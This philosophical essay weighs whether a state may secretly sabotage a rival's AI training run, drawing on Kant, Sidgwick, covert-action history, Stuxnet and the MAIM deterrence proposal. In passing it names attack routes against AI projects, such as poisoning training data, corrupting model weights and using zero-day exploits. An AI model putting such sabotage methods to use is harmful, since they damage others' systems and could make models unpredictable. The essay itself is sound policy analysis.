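Later review is impossible when a government hides both its decision and the result. The public knows that the police use unmarked cars and lacks only the details, but for many intelligence operations abroad it does not know whether the government uses the method at all. Public debate before an operation is also harder when the target is foreign. The police can say that they use covert methods only against people suspected of certain serious crimes. A government that described its foreign targets as precisely could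 warn them and provoke a diplomatic crisis, so it is more likely to cite threats to national security, which could mean almost anything.

Waiting does not always solve the problem, because a secret about a foreign operation has no obvious date on which it becomes harmless. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a champion of open government, believed that the harm from disclosing a secret generally ends while the benefit of publicity does not. But Sagar points out that Bentham made an exception for defense and foreign relations, where he saw hardly any limit to how long secrecy might be necessary. The executive branch then usually decides when to release each file, though the file would let people judge that branch's own conduct.

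Sagar cites an order by President George W. Bush that allowed a sitting president to withhold the papers of past presidents. Bush issued it shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release. Historians expected those papers to contain information on the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels. Bush's father and several members of his administration had been involved in some way in the events the papers covered. Officials had also destroyed documents during the affair. Even when officials release a file, the leaders responsible may have left politics, so voters can no longer remove them.

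Sagar counts the Iran-Contra investigations and Britain's Scott Inquiry into arms exports to Iraq as partial successes. Public controversy had forced both governments to cooperate. But such controversy arises only once a secret is exposed, and if State B still believes that its run failed by accident, nobody will demand an inquiry.

State A might object that disclosing an attack would reveal a method it wants to use again. The police have the same worry about informants, and Bruno accepts that disclosing too much about such methods would do harm even after a case is closed. State A therefore has a good reason to hide the software flaw that let its saboteurs in, but it could still describe the attack and give its reasons without identifying the flaw.

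### Refusing to confirm or deny

Governments often refuse to confirm or deny secret operations. In American law, an agency gives a Glomar response when it refuses to say whether a requested document exists. An ordinary refusal can reveal too much. If someone asks an intelligence agency for its file on a plan to sabotage a particular laboratory, and the agency replies that the file is secret, it has admitted that there is a plan.

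Gosseries and Parr think that such refusals can pass Kant's test if the government states the maxim generally enough. Officials could announce that they will not confirm a document's existence when they have legitimate grounds for withholding the document and confirming that it exists would defeat the purpose. For this to work, the public must be able to discuss which grounds are legitimate, and there must be procedural checks. The government also openly admits that it sometimes acts on secret grounds, but will not say when.

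State A could adopt the same practice and refuse to comment on any failed training run abroad. It would have to do so even when it was innocent, because if it denied the attacks it had not made, its silence about the others would amount to a confession. The drawback is that some people would suspect State A after genuine accidents. But refusing to comment would be better than the false denials that a deniable operation allows, because it would leave the question open instead of encouraging people to stop asking.

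The comparison is still too favorable to State A. A person who receives a Glomar response knows that an agency has refused the request and can challenge the refusal in court. Since 1974, American judges have had the power to examine classified material themselves in such cases, although Sagar finds that they usually defer to the executive's predictions of harm. State B would have no right to challenge State A's refusal in such a court, and State A's citizens would have that right only if a law gave it to them.

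Sagar also raises a more general objection to Gutmann and Thompson's criterion. Explaining why something has to be secret can reveal part of the secret, and because the executive decides how much explanation is safe, it can give only very general reasons or none at all. His main evidence is the American intelligence budget. For half a century, officials refused to release even general information about it despite repeated efforts to obtain it, arguing that disclosure would endanger intelligence sources and methods. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that this debate would soon reveal details of the agencies' activities.

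In 2007, however, Congress passed a law requiring the government to publish the total each year, a single number that officials had treated as too dangerous to release. This supports Sagar's worry about letting the executive decide, but it also suggests that the legislature could address the problem by specifying beforehand what officials must disclose.

Colby (1989), in *Public Policy Secret Action*, argued that even in peacetime a democratic society "must have and respect some secrets", but that decisions about covert action should go through a constitutional process. For covert action in wartime, he proposed the criteria of self-defense and proportionality. Citizens could debate both criteria without knowing about any particular operation. But State A acts in peacetime, before anyone has attacked it, so it would need to explain what it was defending itself against. And citizens could judge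 whether its sabotage was proportionate only if they eventually learned what damage it had done.

### What State A would have to publish

*Secret Law* (2018), an article on law that governments keep from the public, gives "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law" as its first principle for reform. If State A applied this principle to sabotage, its citizens would know what kinds of attack the government could secretly order, though not which ones it had ordered. A policy that met both of Gutmann and Thompson's conditions would need to contain at least the following.

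| Part of the policy | What State A would publish | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | What makes a project a target, how strong the evidence must be, and who decides | Which projects it is watching, and its sources |
| Permitted means | The kinds of damage it may do | The software flaw or supplier it uses |
| Limits | What it may never do, and when it must stop | The timing of an attack |
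| Disclosure | The date for releasing its reasons and the results | Methods still in use, and the names of people at risk |

The triggers would be the hardest part of the policy to write. An unmarked police car enforces a speed limit posted on a sign, so drivers can avoid a fine by slowing down. State B would need an equally clear rule. State A might say that it will consider sabotage only if a training run exceeds a stated size, its developers have refused outside inspection, and diplomacy has failed. State B could then avoid an attack by accepting inspection. If the policy referred only to threats to State A's security, State B would not know what to change, and State A's citizens could not tell whether a later attack followed the policy.

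The permitted means matter because some sabotage could make State B's system more dangerous. Stopping a run costs State B time and money, but secretly altering the model could leave it with a finished system that behaves unpredictably, which might be worse than the danger State A wanted to prevent. The policy should forbid such alterations, along with attacks that could injure people or spread to hospitals and power stations. Bruno argues that the duty of openness becomes stronger when an agency uses morally hazardous methods such as deception or blackmail. To blackmail State B's engineers, State A would have to include blackmail among the permitted means and persuade its citizens to accept it.

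The limits would also show whether State A cared about safety or about winning. The policy could cap the delay from any attack at four months and require a new decision before each further attack. It could also require State A to keep its own projects under the same published limit and to stop its attacks as soon as State B accepted inspection. Without such terms, State A could delay State B's projects in the name of safety and use the time to overtake it. The policy should also forbid State A to issue false denials or plant evidence that points to a third country.

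State A would have to set the disclosure date before an attack, when it could not yet know whether the result would embarrass it. The date might be two years after the attack, or earlier if State A's role became public. Someone who had not ordered the attack would have to approve any postponement. State A could release its reasons before its methods. The review would also need records. Pozen points to Sweden, where government departments list their documents in an official register, and suggests that even a register open only to officials would make it harder for files to disappear.

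A government could require officials to write the public explanation before they act. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, has made a similar proposal, that American intelligence agencies have a "concrete and comprehensive plan" for responding convincingly to a leak about any action related to the American homeland or Americans. In a 2014 intelligence bill, Representative Jan Schakowsky proposed requiring such a plan for covert actions. Goldsmith compares the result to the Front-Page Rule, the idea that officials should not do in secret what they could not defend if it appeared on a newspaper's front page.

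Writing the explanation before the attack might stop an operation that nobody could defend. But Goldsmith's plan deals with leaks, so officials would never have to use the explanation if the operation stayed hidden. They might also prepare a convincing but false account. A fixed disclosure date would require them to give the explanation, and a false account would be easier to detect if State A released its records at the same time.

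State A might prefer to publish only the number of attacks it carries out each year. Pozen mentions that the American public receives aggregate statistics about surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which a special court oversees in secret. A total reveals little when it covers many cases, but State A might sabotage only one or two projects in a decade. If it reported one attack in a year when State B had lost one important training run, State B could easily guess that State A had sabotaged that run. If State A waited several years to report the number, its citizens would still not know why it had attacked or what damage it had done. To review the attack, they would need the explanation and the records, which State B could also read.

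## Whether secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right

Kant took a maxim's need for secrecy as a sign of injustice, and defenders of second-order publicity accept secrecy only if the public can approve the policy beforehand and review the details later. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a view that could free State A from both demands. As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone it affects. Because openness can change an act's effects, he concluded that an act may be right if done secretly even when it would be wrong to do it openly.

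### Exceptions that must stay rare

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), begins with exceptions to moral rules that anybody could announce. A voter may give a false answer when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. If everyone did so, nobody would trust such answers, and votes would be even harder to discover. Other exceptions do good only while most people keep a useful rule, just as a bridge that an army may break can still carry a single traveler. If someone breaks such a rule openly, others may copy him. So it may be right to do in secret, Sidgwick writes, "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world".

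The danger of imitation depends on why people keep the rule. Sidgwick compares celibacy with lying, since either would be a disaster if everyone practiced it. People can safely agree that celibacy is permissible because most of them will want to marry anyway, but the feeling against lying depends on the belief that lying is wrong and would fade if people agreed that anyone may lie at will. Governments refrain from peacetime sabotage for both kinds of reasons. They fear retaliation, and would still fear it even if everyone agreed that sabotage was sometimes right. But some also hold back because they think sabotage is wrong, and this restraint would weaken if a respected state openly practiced and defended it.

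State A could argue that secrecy avoids setting a dangerous precedent. Suppose that State B's project really would cause a catastrophe. An open attack would prevent it, but State C could then cite State A's example to justify attacking some other project on much weaker evidence. A secret attack would also prevent the catastrophe, without giving State C an example to cite. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) and describe a similar case. A general secretly spares a deserter from life imprisonment so that the man's two small children will not grow up without a father. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. Because hardly anyone knows, the family benefits and the army is no weaker.

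Only a clandestine operation would give State A all of this protection. After a covert operation, other governments may learn that saboteurs can get away with it. An open secret is worse, because other states can follow the example without knowing what evidence State A had or what limits it observed. Even a perfectly clandestine attack sets a precedent inside State A, whose saboteurs will remember that it worked and that nobody objected. Sidgwick himself was wary of professions that exempt themselves from ordinary morality. He thought they had mostly relaxed the rules for the convenience of individuals, with little benefit to the community.

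### Hiding the doctrine as well as the act

Most people believe that secrecy cannot turn a bad act into a good one. Sidgwick thought this belief was useful, because people already tend to hide their wrongdoing and others can only disapprove of what they know about. He therefore concluded that the opposite opinion, that secrecy can make an act right, "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call this view esoteric morality, a morality that only some people are supposed to know.

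State A would then have to hide both the sabotage and its belief that secret sabotage can be right. Piper (1978) points out in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* that if people know someone breaks rules whenever this does the most good, and they can tell when it would, they can work out when he is secretly breaking them. Likewise, if State B knew State A's doctrine, it would suspect State A after every failed training run and give no weight to its denials. State A would do better to denounce sabotage publicly, which would be a form of the mendacious publicity that Kant condemned. It could not let its citizens debate even a general policy on sabotage.

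Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Gosseries and Parr, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nevertheless think Sidgwick's doctrine might pass Kant's test if its maxim were simply that any means that serve the utilitarian ideal are appropriate. But this maxim is even broader than "We will use secret means against grave dangers" and has the same fault.

### Weighing the benefit against exposure

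The argument from precedent amounts to a short calculation. Let B be the net benefit of an attack that stays hidden. This is the harm State A expects to prevent, allowing for the chance that State B's project was never dangerous, minus the harm done by the delay and any lies. Let p be the probability that others ever discover State A's part. Let L be the damage if they do, including retaliation and a weaker norm against sabotage. The argument supports the attack only if B > p × L.

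Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100 and L is 400, in whatever units measure good and harm.

| Probability of exposure (p) | Expected damage (p × L) | Benefit minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 60 |
| 25% | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 120 | −20 |
| 100% (an open attack) | 400 | −300 |

The verdict changes when the chance of exposure reaches 25 percent, which is B divided by L. At a 10 percent chance, State A should attack, but it should not make the same attack openly. The benefit, B, is 100 in both cases, and only the chance of exposure differs.

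The last row assumes that an open attack would do as much damage as a secret one that others discovered. It might do less, because State A could explain its evidence and say when it would stop, and nobody would catch it in a lie. If the damage fell to 50, the open attack would have a net benefit of 50. The secret attack would then be better only if p were below 12.5 percent.

Repeated attacks also increase p. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save four others, without anyone suspecting. They accept that this would be right if the surgeon could be certain of perfect secrecy. But they add that real surgeons never have such certainty, and that the more often surgeons did it, the more likely people would be to find out. They therefore think it would probably be better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it. State A's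 attack is far milder, but its officials can't be certain of secrecy either. By the third attack, State B's engineers would have three failed runs to compare. If this raised p from 10 to 30 percent, the third attack would no longer be justified.

Officials are likely to put p too low. The people who estimate it have often planned the operation and want it to go ahead. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, lists self-serving rationalization among the familiar dangers of always calculating consequences. His example is a taxpayer who fudges his return to buy a huge television and reasons that he is stimulating the economy. Officials may also think mainly about the weeks after the attack, although a defector or a leaked file could expose it ten years later, when they have left office and others must deal with the damage. They could ask outsiders to check their estimate, but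 that would increase p because more people would know about the operation. If they estimate 10 percent when the true figure is 30, they will expect a net benefit of 60 from an attack with an expected loss of 20.

### The objections of Williams and Hooker

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Sen and Williams, in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), define it as an outlook that favors arrangements in which "a utilitarian elite controls a society" whose majority may not share its beliefs. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this criticism. They imagine white administrators discussing how best to govern the local people. The administrators consult one another and the imperial government, but never those people, and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best. State A's officials would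 be in a similar position, since they could not ask State B's engineers whether the project had safeguards the officials had missed.

But de Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that secrecy is therefore always wrong. They also reject attempts to rule it out by definition, such as Bernard Gert's definition of morality as a public system that everyone judged by it can understand. They reply that someone deciding what to do can still ask whether a secret act would be best, and that answering this question requires a moral argument. They are right, because if State A's leaders believed that secrecy would save millions of lives, a definition of "morality" would give them no reason to change their minds.

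Brad Hooker objects as a rule-consequentialist, someone who judges acts by the moral code that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. His *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgment, for teaching and for justifying one's behavior to others. He would reject a secret code for an elite even if it did more good. A rule that lets a state sabotage its rivals whenever it expects to escape discovery would fail Hooker's requirement, because nobody could use it to justify an attack to the victim.

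The reply concerns Hooker's exception, which allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine an army whose soldiers can follow only one simple rule, to hold their posts until ordered to retreat. If allowed to judge for themselves when a position was hopeless, they would run from the slightest threat and the country would fall. One soldier with exceptional judgment sees that resistance is useless and escapes. A television crew then asks him why he left. If he explains the exception, other soldiers will start using it, so he may have to lie to prevent a disaster. Hooker's own rule would then require secrecy.

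State A also claims to be preventing a disaster, so Hooker's view does not clearly forbid its attack. But secrecy is needed in the soldier's case because of the assumption that nobody else can apply the exception properly. State A would have to assume the same of other governments, including those with better evidence than its own. If they could understand a rule that allowed interference only against certain dangers, State A could publish the rule and hide only the details of an attack, and so would not need an esoteric morality.

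### If every state reasons the same way

Sidgwick thought that in a community of enlightened utilitarians these paradoxes would vanish. No member could justify telling a lie that he admitted others in his position should not tell, because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently. His argument for secret exceptions therefore needs a society in which most people keep the rule for other reasons. He thought that even there a conscientious person could "very rare[ly]" be sure enough of this to act on it.

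State A is in a poor position to know whether its secret attack would be a rare exception. Its rivals also have intelligence services and can make the same calculation, so each might conclude that its own attack would be the exception. State A also cannot find out how rare such attacks are, because other states would hide theirs just as carefully. If secret attacks are in fact common, the norm that State A hopes to protect has already largely failed, even if nobody has exposed any of them.

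De Lazari-Radek and Singer do require anyone who acts on an esoteric morality to ask whether he would accept others doing the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including the act's remaining secret. As with Kant's test of universal adoption, State A would have to accept sabotage of its own training runs, here by a rival with equally good evidence and an equally good chance of staying hidden. Secrecy would not make the sabotage much easier to accept, since State A would lose the four months whether or not it learned why.

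Piper doubts that the paradoxes would vanish even in Sidgwick's ideal community. Drawing on an argument by D. H. Hodgson, she considers a promise between two people who each do whatever has the best results and know this about each other. The promise adds value to the promised act only if it makes the other person expect the act more, but the other person has reason to expect it more only if the promise has already added value. Each condition depends on the other, so the promise changes nothing. If State A and State B both accepted Sidgwick's doctrine and promised not to sabotage each other, each would know that the other would break the promise if a hidden attack seemed better.

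Several philosophers have replied that promises could work in such a community. Singer argued in 1972 that keeping promises usually has good results, so people would come to expect it, and Allan Gibbard appealed to a history of kept agreements. Piper answers that these replies assume the practice whose origin they need to explain. Her argument applies less strongly to governments, which already have a long history of agreements and can send inspectors instead of relying on promises. But it still shows that a promise not to sabotage would, by itself, give little assurance between states that both held this doctrine.

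Piper concludes that secrecy would be a permanent part of utilitarianism. She compares the secret utilitarian to a parent who hides his reasons from his children for their own good. Parents can justify this because children grow up and can then judge those reasons for themselves, but the utilitarian can never reveal his reasons to other people. State A also could not excuse its secrecy as a temporary step toward an open agreement, since it would have to keep hiding the doctrine from the governments it was negotiating with.

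### Good results and the right to decide

If B is greater than p × L, the attack has better expected results than doing nothing. But the calculation cannot give anyone the legitimacy to decide on the attack. A lone hacker with the same evidence, method and chance of staying hidden would get the same answer as State A's cabinet, and legitimacy is supposed to distinguish between them.

State B's complaint that State A had no right to decide alone does not depend on discovery. It would be equally valid if State B's engineers always blamed a faulty chip. A utilitarian might reply that legitimacy is valuable only for its effects, such as trust and willing cooperation, and that L already includes the loss of these. On that view, however, State A's lack of authority would not matter as long as nobody discovered the attack. Lowering p would also make the attack easier to justify, while making it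 less likely that anyone could ever hold State A to account for it.

Sidgwick's argument would not exempt State A from blame either. He thought that rebellions are sometimes morally necessary, but that society should still resist them vigorously and punish the leaders of those that fail, because otherwise people would rebel without good cause. By the same reasoning, State A's attack could be right, and other governments could still be right to condemn and punish it.

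At most, then, the argument could show that the attack did more good than harm. If the attack stayed hidden, only State A could judge whether it had, and even its leaders would never see what State B's finished system would have done.

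## What secrecy gains and costs the attacking state

State A's officials could want secrecy on practical grounds, without sharing Sidgwick's moral theory. An attack announced in advance might fail, an admitted one might start a war, and either could bring condemnation. State A can hide its method, its authorship or its reasons for attacking. Public justification depends mainly on the reasons, and a good argument for concealing a software flaw may not support concealing why State A used it.

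### Surprise and continued access

An army can overwhelm a defender who sees it coming, but Rovner and colleagues point out that saboteurs can't, because they rely on the defender not knowing about the intrusion. If State B's engineers discover it early, they can change their procedures before the damage builds up.

State A also has a reason to stay quiet after an attack, because publicity could expose software flaws it wants to use again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects. Such attacks could poison training data, corrupt a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or disrupt the software that copes with faulty chips. According to the paper, an attacker can spy on most AI companies with only a zero-day exploit for an iPhone or for Slack, an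 office messaging program. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can fix it for everyone, and State A can then no longer use it against other projects. Stuxnet used four unknown flaws in Windows, and Microsoft fixed all of them within months of the program's discovery in 2010.

This supports hiding the method for as long as State A might use it again, but not hiding why it attacked. Explaining why can be difficult, because the evidence can expose a source. If State A cited a test result that only six engineers had seen, State B would know where to look for the spy. But State A could still describe what it feared and what kind of evidence it had.

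State A may not be able to hide the attack for long. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they might well notice interference before the run ends. They could then return to the last version saved before the sabotage and lose only the work done since. To delay State B by four months, State A would need damage that went unnoticed for about that long, or several attacks in a row.

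Rovner and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in covert operations generally. Operations large enough to matter strategically run a high risk of discovery, while those small enough to stay hidden tend to achieve little. The effects of sabotage accumulate slowly, so a state in a hurry needs a larger campaign, which is easier to notice. State A plans to act only when it expects the danger soon, so it would have little time, and State B might already be on its guard.

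### Control of escalation

If State A never admits the attack, State B's leaders can more easily choose not to retaliate. The political scientist Austin Carson develops this argument in *Secret Wars* (2018), a book about covert intervention in other countries' wars. One of his examples is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. According to Lawfare's review of the book, the Soviet Union intervened covertly even though it had good reason to expect that the United States would detect its pilots. The United States did detect them, but kept its enemy's secret for about half a century.

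Carson's explanation is that both governments feared a larger war. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a covert intervention is hidden from hawkish politicians and voters who might demand more. It can also signal to the rival government that the intervener means to limit its action. The rival may help keep the secret for the same reasons. None of this depends on deceiving the rival, and according to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2018), Carson finds that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions.

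State B's leaders might know who sabotaged their training run. They would have to retaliate or look weak if State A claimed responsibility publicly, but if State A said nothing, they could simply tell their citizens that the run had failed.

The theory fits State A imperfectly. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, notes that the theory applies to limited wars, in which the outside powers hold back some of their strength. The United States and the Soviet Union were fighting over a third country and both wanted to keep the war there, whereas State A attacks State B's own project in peacetime. State B would still have a reason to avoid a war, but it might think that losing its lead in AI was too serious to ignore.

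### Israel's silence after the 2007 strike

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is a closer comparison because Israel was acting against a project that had not yet become dangerous, although Syria knew at once who was responsible. According to Spector and Cohen's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, seven Israeli warplanes destroyed the building near al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, on September 6. The CIA later identified it as a nearly complete nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and modeled on one that produced plutonium for weapons.

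Israel imposed a news blackout and did not comment on the strike. PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* quotes the memoir of President George W. Bush, who wrote that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, rejected a suggestion to go public. Olmert wanted "total secrecy" so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel forced to retaliate. According to Ynetnews, the Israelis expected that Assad would prefer to keep quiet if they did not boast about the strike, because he had broken his commitments to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by failing to report the reactor and because its destruction would humiliate him.

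Assad did much as they expected and did not retaliate. Syria complained only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped explosives in a remote area. Two weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unfinished military facility, and in October his government demolished what was left of it.

The United States also stayed silent for seven months. On April 24, 2008, American officials explained why in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had feared that if the reactor and its destruction became public, Syria would feel "great pressure to retaliate". They now thought this risk had receded, and they hoped disclosure would help in negotiations with North Korea and increase pressure on Iran and Syria. They released a video and photographs of the reactor's interior, describing the photographs only as information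 they had acquired. This allowed them to explain what Israel had bombed and why it was alarming without naming a source.

Israel's silence may have helped keep the peace, but the case does not prove that it did. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, had relied on analysts who predicted that Assad would go to war if the United States bombed the reactor. Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, had wanted the Americans to send stealth bombers and expected Assad to show restraint. Hayden later told Ynetnews that Dagan had been right and his own analysts wrong. If so, Assad might have held back even if the attacker had openly claimed responsibility.

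Silence also kept Israel from openly using the strike to send Iran a message. Israel had first pressed the United States to bomb the reactor because, according to Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018), an American strike would also have sent Iran a clear message. Israel acknowledged its own attack in March 2018, more than ten years after carrying it out, and DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* suggested that the admission might be a message to Iran.

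Only part of this argument would apply to State A. It would have reason not to claim the attack publicly, even if State B already knew about it, and to withhold its explanation while State B might retaliate, a period the Americans judged to be seven months in the Syrian case. But State B's leaders might be less willing than Assad to keep quiet. He was hiding a reactor he should have reported, whereas State B's project may be lawful and well known. A company in State B might not want to tell investors that saboteurs had got in, but the government could see more advantage in accusing State A.

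### Political and legal costs

Israel had openly claimed an earlier attack of this kind, the June 1981 bombing of Osiraq, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Two days after the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended it at a press conference as "anticipatory self-defense". As Spector and Cohen recount, the United States suspended deliveries of F-16 warplanes to Israel for two months, and the UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. The General Assembly then passed a critical resolution by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. After the 2007 strike, the Security Council did not debate the attack and no Arab government commented on it. Only North Korea strongly condemned it.

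Secrecy probably accounts for some of the difference, because governments had little official information to respond to. But they stayed quiet even after the American briefing in April 2008. The targets also differed. Iraq had declared Osiraq and accepted inspections there, while Syria had hidden a reactor well suited to making plutonium. Syria was also more isolated than Iraq. The governments that stayed quiet did not necessarily approve, but their muted response suggests that an attacker with persuasive evidence may lose less by publishing it than officials fear.

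The best figures on secret operations come from American attempts to replace foreign governments, not from sabotage. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt attempts between 1947 and 1989. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) report in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of her book, that 25 of the covert attempts, or 39 percent, brought a US-backed government to power. Four of the six overt attempts succeeded.

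Six overt cases are too few for a firm comparison. If one of the four successes had failed, the success rate would have been 50 percent. According to O'Rourke, the United States was also more likely to act openly when success mattered a great deal or when covert attempts had already failed, so the figures cannot show that secrecy caused the failures. She could count only operations that left some trace in the records. Replacing a government is also harder than delaying a computing project.

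Operations against existing enemies failed eighteen times before the first success, in Afghanistan in 1989. Preventive operations, which targeted states that might become a threat later, succeeded about half the time. State A's attack is also preventive, but the United States did best against weak states that were democracies and allies, and a leading AI power would be a much harder target. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to have a militarized dispute with the United States over the next ten years.

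According to O'Rourke, American leaders kept trying because covert action lowers the chance of success moderately but lowers the cost dramatically, so officials decide they might as well try even when they expect to fail. In his introduction to the roundtable, Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may also take more risks if they think they can escape blame. This is a disadvantage of secrecy for the attacking state as well as a benefit, because State A's leaders might order an attack on evidence they would have thought too weak to defend in public.

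The benefits of secrecy may not last either. O'Rourke found that most of the covert operations did not stay secret. The War on the Rocks (2019) review notes that many also had harmful consequences their planners had not expected. The best-known failure is the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, in which Cuban exiles with secret American backing tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. The invasion brought Cuba closer to the Soviet Union and helped cause the Cuban Missile Crisis, as a review for the Modern War Institute at West Point notes.

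### Stuxnet and implausible deniability

The secrecy around Stuxnet broke down in stages. Researchers have traced an early version to 2007. In June 2010 a security firm in Belarus found it on a customer's computers in Iran, because it had spread beyond the Natanz plant. By the end of that year, researchers had worked out that it attacked centrifuges, and Iran's president had admitted to some damage. In June 2012 the *New York Times* published a detailed account of how the United States and Israel had created it, though neither government has published its reasons for the attack. The method therefore stayed secret for about three years and the authorship for about five.

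Stuxnet's exposure did not lead to war, but it gave other programmers a sophisticated weapon to study. The attackers gained only a limited delay. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Rovner and colleagues report that Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose during the attack. They attribute the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to sanctions and diplomacy, and think that sabotage at most contributed.

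Scholars use the term "implausible deniability" for open secrets like this and for denials that hardly anybody believes. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich wrote about it in 2018, and Rovner and colleagues apply it to saboteurs who want the victim to recognize their work. In February 2025, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave President Donald Trump a golden pager, after thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded in September 2024.

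Such hints can affect a rival's plans. Rovner and colleagues argue that a state that believes it has a technological advantage may become more cautious if it discovers sabotage and can tell who did it. Doubt can also help the attacker. Engineers who suspect an intruder but cannot find one may stop trusting their machines and one another, which can harm the victim as much as the damage itself.

Implausible deniability is nevertheless a poor way to communicate a demand. If State A ruined State B's training run and let State B guess who was responsible, State B would learn that State A was capable and hostile, but not whether State A objected to the model's size, its military uses or its safety testing. State B would therefore not know what to change.

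### A threat that rivals have to know about

MAIM makes this problem harder to avoid because its purpose is deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to superintelligence may dominate its rivals if it keeps control of its system and will endanger everyone if it loses control, so rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. Defending the project would be very difficult, since putting a huge data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understands this should expect to lose its investment and decide not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, though states would have to work to keep it stable.

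*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an advantage in hiding attacks. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". The preceding paragraph, however, says that "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", which means that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

State A could announce that it is ready to sabotage certain projects and still hide how it would do so. But sabotage that State B mistakes for an accident deters nobody. State B's engineers would replace the chip they believed to be faulty and start again, and their government would learn nothing about what State A will not tolerate.

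In a simple model, sabotage deters State B only if State B thinks it is likely enough, however often State A actually carries it out. Let V be the value to State B of finishing its project, C the cost of trying, and q State B's own estimate of the probability that sabotage will stop it. Ignoring other risks, State B will go ahead if (1 − q) × V > C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 and C is 20. State B will then give up only if it puts q at 80 percent or more. If State A secretly ruins every attempt but State B puts q at 5 percent, State B will expect a gain of 75 and keep trying.

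Several failures in a row would make State B suspicious and raise q, but State A's sabotage would then be harder to hide. Announcing a readiness to sabotage has the same effect, because the better State B understands the threat, the more likely it is to look for an intruder whenever a run fails. State B may also blame State A for accidents, which could start the kind of escalation that common knowledge is supposed to prevent.

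### The dispute over whether MAIM would work

Critics doubt that states could see enough to make the threat work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage it. And if each side expected to be attacked as soon as it looked close to success, each would have a reason to attack first.

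Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and agreed limits. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM with inspections, but it does little for State A, which has no inspections. If State A attacked a cloud service that it mistook for a dangerous project and never explained why, State B would have no chance to correct the mistake.

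A second dispute concerns red lines, the thresholds that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a country could approach such a threshold in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. MIRI thinks that waiting for fully automated research would leave almost no time to respond. It also considers the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but need inspections to know when to carry it out.

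Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion would probably take months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show that a rival has crossed a line. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it does not know who would carry it out.

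A threat can work even if nobody knows who is making it. A state that expects its project to be ruined may abandon it without knowing who would attack. But sabotage can show State B what conduct to avoid only if State B realizes that it was sabotaged and knows what provoked the attack. State A could conceal its method and perhaps its identity, but it would have to make its reasons known. If State A remained anonymous and State B wanted to comply, State B would not know whom to ask for a promise that the attacks would stop.

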